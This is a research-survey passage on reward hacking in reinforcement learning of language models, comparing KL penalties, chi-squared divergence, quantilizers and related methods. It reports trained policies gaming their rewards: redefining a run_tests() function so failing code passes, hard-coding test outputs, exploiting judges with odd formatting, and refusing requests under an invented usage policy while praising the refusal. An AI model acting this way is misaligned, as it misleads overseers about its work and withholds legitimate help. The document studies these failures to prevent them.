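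The multiplication experiment shows that real training can end far from this result. The theorem assumes that the policies a network can represent form a convex set, and it models training as alternating between filtering the model's distribution and fitting the network to what remains. Small gradient steps instead favor whichever passing answer is already more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues also found a gap in their own small image-labeling task, where they could calculate the closest perfect solution. Supervised training on that solution preserved old abilities better than reinforcement learning did, which suggests reinforcement learning had not quite reached it.

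Even if training reliably favored policies close to the base model, it would not necessarily favor honest ones. If the base model games a hard problem more often than it solves it, the closest policy that always passes will mostly game it too.

### Forecasting gaming before training

If training only reweighted the base model's responses, samples taken before training would be enough to predict how much the trained model would game. Zhang needed only 16 samples per problem to predict which problems would attract false positives. Predicting when a hack will take over is harder. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of its responses were hacks. The same model could also reach that point at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of samples per problem.

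The SimHack simulator combines measurements of the starting model with data from earlier training runs. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities and then updates them, including for problems outside the current batch. It fits the size of these updates to real runs in the same environment. Repeating the simulation gives a range of estimates for when hacking takes over.

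In the main test, the simulator learned from ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model and made predictions for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. The hack was to supply a test function that accepted wrong answers. The researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems to measure the starting probabilities.

The simulator's predictions of the median step at which half of the responses were hacks were off by 11.3% on average across eight recipes. Predictions based on five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, because the timing varied so much between runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes by risk more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and all got the same default value. Without it, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

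Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose among orderings of the training problems. In real runs, the four orderings chosen this way delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared with four standard ones, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before the takeover. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier takeover than many of the alternatives did. The researchers suggest that this ordering concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct answers are left to compete with hacks.

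In a second environment, the model could earn the reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that passed these tests without solving the problem were ordinary incorrect attempts, and few had hard-coded the expected outputs. Yet the hard-coded programs eventually dominated training, so the most common failure at the start isn't always the one that spreads. One would expect this if training favors tricks that work on many problems, because hard-coding works wherever the tests are visible, while an ordinary bug rarely helps on a second problem.

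The forecasts require a detector for the hack and reference runs, on the same set of problems, in which the hack has already appeared. A developer can use them to predict which recipe will delay a known hack, but not to anticipate one that never appeared in the reference runs. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the method saves computation only when a developer wants to compare several recipes.

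## What the penalty does in real training runs

A training program can't sum over every possible response to calculate the KL divergence, so it estimates the divergence from the responses the policy has just written. For each token, the program looks up the policy's probability and the base model's, and subtracts

β · [ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln π0(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

from the reward. In the usual arrangement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, this penalty applies at every token, while the reward model's score comes once, at the end. A token to which the policy gives 50% and the base model 10% loses 1.61β. A token with those probabilities reversed gains 1.61β. Over a whole response, these penalties add up to β times the log ratio.

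### Estimators and their faults

Write ρ for the ratio π/π0 at a sampled token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares three estimators that need only this ratio:

k1 = ln ρ

k2 = (ln ρ)² / 2

k3 = 1/ρ + ln ρ − 1

A program can also calculate the exact divergence at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary. InstructGPT used k1, and DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used k3.

The table shows the three estimators applied to a base model that rhymes in 1% of its summaries and a policy that rhymes in half of them. Each summary is treated as a single choice. The true divergence is 1.61 nats.

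| Sampled response | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | −0.68 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Rhyming summary | 3.91 | 7.65 | 2.93 |
| Average | 1.61 | 3.94 | 1.61 |

Both k1 and k3 are right on average, but only k1 can be negative for a single sample. The average of k2 is far too high here because the two distributions differ so much.

An estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each sampled token and which tokens the policy samples, but differentiating the estimate alone captures only the first effect. The correct gradient of the divergence weights each sampled token by ln ρ, while differentiating k3 weights it by 1 − 1/ρ. If a token has become 1,000 times more likely than under the base model, the correct weight is 6.9 and k3 gives 0.999. If it has become 1,000 times less likely, the correct weight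 is −6.9 and k3 gives −999.

The weight that k3 gives to a newly common token never exceeds 1, however improbable the token used to be, so a k3 penalty discourages a rare exploit less than the theory assumes. On average, its gradient matches that of forward KL, which mainly penalizes a policy for dropping the base model's behaviors.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, corrects the fault by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. Differentiating this product adds k3 to the token's weight, which becomes (1/ρ + ln ρ − 1) + (1 − 1/ρ) = ln ρ. DeepSeek says the change made convergence more stable.

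### Setting β and limiting each update

Runs with the same fixed β can end at very different divergences. In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target, which works like an approximate KL budget. They raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

In GRPO, the strength of the KL penalty depends on the spread of rewards as well as on β, because GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If β is 0.1 and a group's standard deviation is 2 points, one nat of KL divergence offsets 0.2 points of the original reward. If training makes the responses more alike and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.2 points, one nat offsets only 0.02 points, so the penalty weakens even though β stays fixed.

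Proximal policy optimization and GRPO also limit how far the policy moves from its own recent version. With an upper limit of 1.3, for example, training stops pushing up a well-rewarded token once it is 1.3 times as likely as when the policy sampled it. The next batch starts from the updated policy, so the changes compound, and the limit controls how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually gets from the base model. Fifty rounds at the limit could raise a token's probability from one in a million to one in two.

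Some evidence for KL penalties concerns only this kind of stability. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes experiments on models trained from scratch, which have no base model to stay close to. The GRPO runs used a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, for diverging from the policy that had generated the current batch. Without that penalty, errors increased over training when rewards were sparse. The penalty clearly helped, but it can't have done so by keeping the model close to a trusted one.

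DeepSeek takes a similar precaution in addition to its KL penalty. It ignores a poorly rewarded response if the current policy has drifted too far from the policy that sampled it.

### Who still uses the penalty

Developers of open models disagree about whether to use the KL penalty. DeepSeek still used one, according to its December 2025 report. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards so that the policy could move further from its starting point, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

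Limited memory can also rule out the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, removed it because two H100 GPUs didn't have enough memory for both the policy and a frozen base model.

These reasons for dropping the penalty concern speed, memory and stability, so they provide little evidence about whether it prevents gaming. Dropping it is easier to defend when a program replaces the reward model, although the model being trained can still exploit loopholes in the program.

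A developer can set β to zero and still use the frozen base model to calibrate the reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) presents CALIF, a method that calibrates the reward this way. When the researchers removed only the KL penalty, the calibrated reward still reduced gaming. In a separate comparison of response quality judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, CALIF had a win rate of 78.1% over standard training, with ties counting as half a win. Setting β to zero saves one pass through the base model, but CALIF needs another to calculate the reward.

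### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of gaming under a KL penalty. Human judgments were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of true utility. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with this "gold" model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized a policy for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

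The gain in gold score rose and then fell along these curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

Best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger b means overoptimization does harm sooner. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is gone at d = exp(a/b), where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

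Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence by the usual formula. The curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve probably fails at very small divergences, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons both improved the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, so the more capable policy did not exploit the proxy more in this comparison.

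Gao and colleagues did most of their runs without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base model. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have. At the same divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores.

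In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given divergence, as the objective is designed to do, but the extra reward came entirely from error in the proxy. If the penalty only has the effect of stopping training early, developers need some measure of true utility to choose β, just as they do to choose a stopping point. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. They also couldn't explain why the limit on each update in proximal policy optimization seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

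Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, and it also diverged further before overoptimization set in. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially. The methods' results were more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A trained policy 10 nats from the base model may therefore have been, in effect, optimized much less than a best-of-n policy at the same divergence.

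### A penalty against a flawed judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used GRPO to optimize policies for the smaller judges' scores.

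Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Policies trained on their scores eventually scored close to 9 with the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse, but didn't prevent it.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a KL penalty would help. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and every policy gamed the judge much as policies trained without a penalty did. Even at 0.1, a gain of one standard deviation in reward offsets ten nats of divergence, so a fairly rare strategy can still be worth learning. A larger coefficient might have prevented the gaming, but it might also have prevented most learning.

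At least one policy trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to fool the gold judge, whose rising scores had made the problem seem solved. All 100 responses that the researchers read from this policy used the same trick. The policy refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added a note praising its own refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the popular benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

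These runs had no KL penalty, so they can't show whether one would have prevented such a strange strategy. They do show that a rising gold score can mean either that the policy has improved or that it has learned to exploit the gold model's errors too. A fall in gold score is therefore stronger evidence of gaming than a rise is of real improvement.

### A coding exploit that the penalty stopped

A penalty worked much better against an exploit in a coding environment. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Each prompt included a note that the function run_tests() would evaluate the solution. The model could define that function itself, and if its version ran without an error, the grader gave it the same 3 points as a correct solution. Code that compiled earned another half point.

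The researchers trained every policy in the table under a system prompt describing an expert programmer. They tested an ordinary KL penalty and a variant they call persona-preserving regularization, both with a coefficient of 0.05. Accuracy is the share of solutions that pass the real tests, and gaming is the share that fail them but include a test function that passes.

| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Gaming, training prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt | Gaming, prompt forbidding it |
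|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 42.0% | 0% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated gaming but also most of the accuracy gain under the training prompt. The toy multiplication experiment showed a similar tradeoff, since a strong penalty kept errors that training would otherwise have removed.

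Persona-preserving regularization applies the penalty under a different prompt from the one used for the reward. The policy earns its reward under the programmer prompt, and the penalty measures how far it diverges from the original model on responses it writes with no system prompt. Zhao and colleagues think of the model's behavior without a system prompt as its default persona, which influences its behavior under every other prompt. The penalty preserves this default and leaves the policy freer to change under the programmer prompt.

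The advantage in accuracy is less certain than the effect on gaming. Accuracy varied between runs by as much as 6.3 points in either direction, more than the difference between the two penalties. The persona-preserving penalty gave higher accuracy under all four test prompts, but the same trained models produced all four results, so they aren't independent. The researchers reported results for the ordinary penalty at only one strength. For the persona-preserving penalty, they tried coefficients from 0.01 to 1 and found that even the weakest kept gaming at or below 0.7% under ordinary prompts, while stronger ones mainly reduced accuracy. A weaker ordinary penalty might also have kept more accuracy.

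The exploit requires too little divergence from the base model to explain why the penalty worked. Before training, Qwen3-4B uses or attempts this exploit in about 0.09% of its responses, so always using it requires a divergence of about 7 nats. At β = 0.05, a 3-point lead in reward outweighs any divergence below 60 nats. GRPO's rescaling changes this 60-nat threshold, but not by enough to change the conclusion. On a problem that the base model can't solve, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty would use the exploit almost every time.

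The penalty must therefore have kept training from reaching that policy. The policy probably sampled the exploit occasionally, but the exploit did not become more common. Each of the 200 updates used 256 responses, and the original model would have produced about 46 uses or attempts in that many responses. The small change in accuracy suggests that the penalty held back changes of every kind.

In supervised training, however, a forward KL version of Zhao and colleagues' penalty did not stop Qwen3-4B from learning to cheat from demonstrations. Under the training prompt, the model cheated 74.2% of the time with the penalty and 69.0% without it. Under other prompts, the penalty reduced cheating from 69.5% to 10.7%. Every demonstration contains the exploit, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to find it before training can reinforce it, which gives a penalty more opportunity to interfere.

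*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* offers more evidence that a penalty can work without applying directly to the exploit. A language model predicts the tokens of a prompt as well as those of its answer, and the researchers penalized the policy only for changing its predictions on the prompt. Changing the probability of a response, however rare, incurred no direct penalty. Gaming still stayed below 3% in three environments where standard training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was as good or better. The same parameters produce both sets of predictions, so protecting one can restrict how the other changes.

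### Reference resets and gradient regularization

Periodically resetting the frozen base model can produce a better policy than lowering β, even though the optimum is the same. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. Resets didn't help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

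The proposed explanation concerns how sharply the reward changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. If a tiny change to the parameters would lower the reward a lot, the policy may be relying on a quirk of the reward model. After each reset, the gradient of the reward grew at first, then shrank once the reward had leveled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The next round of training could then start from a region where the reward was more reliable.

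Gradient regularization aims for flatter regions directly, by penalizing the squared length of the gradient instead of the divergence from a base model. The program moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, calculates the gradient again, and uses the difference to adjust the update. Each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

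The researchers compared this method with a KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a small language model that could see the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
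| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made little difference to the larger one's. When the judge checked them, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without regularization, because the model learned to fool the judge with strange formatting, such as extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented this drop. This is the clearest case of a KL penalty keeping a policy from exploiting a flawed judge, although the results for the larger model come from single runs.

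Gradient regularization did best in all four columns, but the proof supporting it assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. The researchers also warn that a faulty reward can have flat regions. If a judge overrates every long answer, for example, small changes to a long answer won't affect its score much, so the method does little to discourage long answers.

### Why the results differ

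The penalty prevented gaming in the coding environment, but it did not prevent gaming of the judges that Liu and colleagues trained. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping. One hypothesis is that the penalty works better against a rare, distinct exploit than against a gradual drift in style.

A program either redefines the test function or it doesn't, so few updates reinforce this exploit until it becomes fairly common, and a penalty that slows all change may keep it rare until the run ends. By contrast, nearly every group contains some responses that fit a judge's taste in style slightly better than the rest, so nearly every update can move the policy toward that taste. The first steps also add very little divergence, since small gains in a normally distributed score require only a fraction of a nat.

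The strange formatting on GSM8K fits this hypothesis fairly well. It was probably rare in the base model, and the penalty helped the larger policy even though the reward came from a judge. But the smaller policy's accuracy rose by only 3.5 points with the penalty, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

The experiments also differ in ways that could by themselves account for the results. Zhao and colleagues stopped after 200 updates, while Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps. A penalty that only delays gaming would appear to work in the shorter run. The GSM8K researchers searched for the best penalty strength, whereas the coding experiment used one value. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence, while the later studies mostly compared them after a similar amount of training. A penalty that only slows the policy's divergence from the base model can therefore look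 useful in the later studies even if it shows no benefit at equal divergence.

A direct test would use a reward that has a rare exploit and mildly favors some style, then train the same base model on it at several values of β. The runs would need to continue well after a policy trained without a penalty has learned both. If the hypothesis is right, a moderate penalty should keep the exploit rare while the style continues to drift. If the penalty only delays gaming, the exploit should eventually become common too.

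## Other ways to measure distance from the base model

The KL penalty may fail to stop gaming partly because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π0, and the logarithm of even an enormous ratio is small. Other measures of distance penalize large ratios more heavily, and some of them reverse whether gaming or honest work is farther from the base model.

We can compare them using the earlier example, in which a one-in-a-million exploit scores 20 standard deviations above the average of ordinary, normally distributed work. Raising the average score by 3 standard deviations took 4.5 nats of KL divergence through honest improvement, but only 1.65 through using the exploit 15% of the time.

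### Chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself over the policy's responses and subtracts one:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = E[ π(y) / π0(y) ] − 1.

If a policy follows a strategy of base rate p with probability a, and otherwise keeps the base model's relative odds, this becomes

a²/p + (1 − a)²/(1 − p) − 1.

For gaming 15% of the time, the first term is 0.15²/0.000001, or 22,500, and the others are negligible. An honest policy that moves the whole bell curve up by k standard deviations multiplies the probability of a response z standard deviations above the old average by exp(kz − k²/2). The average of this ratio over the new policy's responses is exp(k²), so the divergence at k = 3 is e⁹ − 1, or 8,102, which is now less than the divergence for gaming.

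Honest improvement can have an even lower chi-squared divergence, because moving the whole curve minimizes KL divergence rather than chi-squared. A policy that always gives a response from the top 0.35% of ordinary work gains the same 3 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 282. The smallest possible value for that gain is about 215.

| Measure | Move the whole curve | Give only the top 0.35% | Game 15% of the time |
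|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, in nats | 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.65 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 8,102 | 282 | 22,500 |
| Largest probability ratio | no limit | 283 | 150,000 |
| Total variation distance | 0.87 | 0.996 | 0.15 |

The reversal depends on how often the base model games and how large a gain is required. If the base model gamed once in 1,000 responses, gaming would require a chi-squared divergence of only about 22. For a gain of 5 standard deviations, even the best honest policy needs about 970,000, against 62,500 for gaming. The figures for honest policies also assume that the normal curve holds far into its upper tail, and they would be higher for a base model that almost never gives excellent answers.

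The reversal also occurs only when gaming is occasional. If the base model follows a strategy with probability p, always following it gives a KL divergence of ln(1/p) and a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1, so the two measures rank such strategies in the same order.

### Capping the probability ratio

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, directly limits the ratio of a behavior's new probability to its probability under the base model. It ranks the base model's behaviors by reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative odds, so no behavior can become more than 1/q times as likely. Sampling from the best 0.1% can therefore raise a strategy's probability from one in a million to at most one in 1,000, however high its reward. In the running example, this quantilizer gains about 3.4 standard deviations from ordinary work and only 0.02 from gaming.

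The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base model is 6.9 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 999. Another policy limited to the same KL divergence could game 55% of the time, while one limited to the same chi-squared divergence could game about 3% of the time.

The cap also limits harm that nobody has thought to measure. With a thousandfold cap, harm that occurs in one of every million base responses can occur in at most one of every 1,000 quantilized ones. But if the base rate of harm is 1%, the same cap would allow harm in every response. The cap also limits legitimate solutions, so a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts can solve it at most 10% of the time after quantilization.

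### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. It measures how much probability moves, regardless of how rare the new behavior was under the base model. In the table, it favors gaming far more strongly than KL divergence does.

Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, an action can become more likely only if it is optimal for the proxy reward. Moving 1% of the probability uses the same amount of the limit whether it goes to a slightly better action or to the best one, so the policy moves all of it to the best one. The policy can also take actions that the base model gives zero probability, which any finite limit on KL divergence, chi-squared divergence or the ratio would rule out.

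Wasserstein distance measures how much probability moves between responses, weighted by how different the old and new responses are. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a version of best-of-n that uses this distance as a penalty. An exploit that looks much like ordinary text would incur only a small penalty.

### A lower bound on true utility

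Chi-squared divergence can also be used to derive a guaranteed gain in true utility from a measured gain in proxy reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation c with true utility is positive over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy achieves less true utility than the base policy.

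One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which some cars are autonomous. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a correlated proxy. When they trained the autonomous cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Let ΔV and Δr be a policy's gains in true utility and proxy reward over the base policy, and σ_V and σ_r the standard deviations of the two under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

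ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/c) · { Δr/σ_r − √[ (1 − c²) · χ² ] }.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² from the base model can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the base model. The mismatch between proxy and utility therefore added at most √χ² times its own standard deviation to the proxy gain.

In the running example, suppose the gaming responses have only average utility and the proxy is otherwise exact. Then c is 0.9998 and √(1 − c²) is about 0.02. For the policy that games 15% of the time, √χ² is 150, so the mismatch could account for 0.02 × 150 = 3 standard deviations, which is the whole gain. The bound therefore guarantees no improvement, and the policy in fact produces none. For the policy that gives only the top 0.35% of responses, the mismatch could account for at most 0.34, so at least 2.66 of the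 3 standard deviations are real improvement.

KL divergence can't replace chi-squared divergence in this bound. Suppose the flaw inflates the reward by 2,000 standard deviations instead of 20 and occurs once in 10 billion responses instead of once in a million. The variance of the error and the correlation c are unchanged. With the same KL divergence of 1.65 nats, a policy can now exploit the flaw 8.4% of the time, for an average error of 168 standard deviations instead of 3. The policy's chi-squared divergence would be about 70 million.

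To use the bound, a developer has to know c, which is hard when the worst errors are rare. In the example, c is below 1 only because of responses that appear once in a million. A check of 10,000 responses would usually miss them and find a perfect correlation, which would suggest that no penalty was needed. If c is 0.9, the guarantee for moving the whole curve disappears at a gain of about 1.65 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy improves both proxy and utility, but no policy makes the right-hand side of the bound positive. In those cases, training on the bound would avoid reward hacking by staying at the base policy.

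### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) uses the same inequality to study training on a fixed set of human comparisons. A reward model fitted to comparisons between the base model's responses has a limited mean squared error on such responses. Its average error on a policy's responses is then at most about √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the base model's responses, where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the base model. This bound loosens as the divergence grows, so the reward model may be less accurate on the policy's responses.

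χPO changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · ln(π/π0) as the policy's implicit reward. χPO instead uses β · [π/π0 + ln(π/π0)], which corresponds to penalizing KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence.

Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, χPO falls short of any other policy by at most an amount on the order of √(C/n), where C is one plus that other policy's chi-squared divergence from the base model. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data covers well. Methods with only a KL penalty lack this protection, because errors on responses that the data barely covers can distort their results. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the best policy, that rewards are bounded and that differences in reward determine labelers' preferences.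 The bound's constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so the bound shows how error shrinks with more data but doesn't give a usable estimate of the error.

They illustrate the failure of KL with a safe response and two rare ones. The safe response is worth 0.5, and the base model gives it half the time. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, and the base model gives each 1 time in 20,000. With 10,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, the best policy under the KL penalty at β = 0.05 gives the worthless response 69% of the time, compared with 0.05% under the χPO penalty. Raising β to 0.1 would reduce the KL figure to 1.5%, but in a more elaborate example the KL penalty fails at every β.

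The difference comes from how much each penalty lets reward raise a response's probability. Under KL, the ratio π/π0 can grow exponentially with reward divided by β, whereas under the combined penalty it grows roughly in proportion to that quantity.

This helps when gaming earns more than honest work. In the earlier example, 10% of base responses are honest and earn 1, one in a million games the reward and earns 2, and the rest earn 0. At β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty games the reward 99.98% of the time. Under the combined penalty, it works honestly 99.96% of the time and games the reward 0.003% of the time. If only one in 1,000 base responses is honest, no β makes honest work the most common outcome under the KL penalty, but any β between about 0.000002 and 0.002 does so under the combined penalty.

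Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarization with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4o as the judge. With ordinary settings, a β of 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons against a fixed baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. With β at 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO only 0.5%. At the same β, χPO stayed much closer to the base model in KL divergence. χPO therefore degraded less than DPO under a weak penalty and long training, but its best score was not clearly higher.

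### Comparing visited states instead of actions

A small change in each action can lead an agent into very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded a policy partly for saving money on insulin. The policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

They therefore measure divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions that each policy visits. They also prove that no penalty on the average per-step difference between the policies' actions guarantees an improvement in true utility. For any such penalty, they construct an environment in which a policy raises the penalized objective but lowers true utility. The theorem concerns per-step averages, whereas a limit on the total KL divergence over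 an episode does restrict which states the agent reaches, because 0.001 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 steps.

For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, because the policy doesn't affect the distribution of prompts. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behavior and estimated the divergence from its output. They tested the penalties in traffic, diabetes and pandemic simulators, on a chatbot scored by a larger reward model, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands. Higher is better.

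| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
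| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

Comparing visited states mattered more than the choice of divergence in the glucose and pandemic simulators. When the penalty compared only actions, chi-squared divergence did slightly worse than KL in three of the five environments. On the chatbot, it beat KL by 0.13 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a developer usually can't do, but they report that chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

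### What a different distance leaves unsolved

Changing the divergence doesn't help when gaming and honest work earn the same reward. Under KL, chi-squared divergence, or a mixture of the two, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability of each response to a prompt by a factor that depends only on the response's reward. Gaming therefore makes up the same share of passing answers as it did under the base model. All these measures also carry over the base model's mistakes about what trusted people would do, a problem the pessimistic imitator was meant to address.

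Chi-squared divergence can also discourage good changes spread over a long response, because it is always at least e^KL − 1. The earlier example of slightly better prose has a KL of 25 nats, so its chi-squared divergence is at least 72 billion. Always following a one-in-a-million exploit has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. The exploit also has the lower KL, at 13.8 nats, but by a much smaller factor.

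More cautious selection can also reduce improvement. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robot models that choose among 75 candidate actions. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 to 9 percentage points from 43.8%, but spreading it very widely lost most of that gain. The paper describes the method as a modest mitigation.

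Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that constraints on the policy suppress valuable improvement and leave open what objective the policy should pursue. Their method assumes that the rewards for a prompt may be wrong by up to some total amount. It minimizes the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in expected reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same corrected rewards. If three responses score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 and the total error may be as large as 1, the method gives them probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, whereas maximizing the original scores would give the first response 100%.

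In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this method reached a peak gain of 1.43 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 0.96 for a method that discourages unfamiliar responses. But Wang and colleagues did not include a chi-squared penalty, and their training used no explicit KL penalty. Their best version also assumes larger reward errors as the policy's KL divergence from the base model grows, so how much it relies on the reward still depends on that distance.

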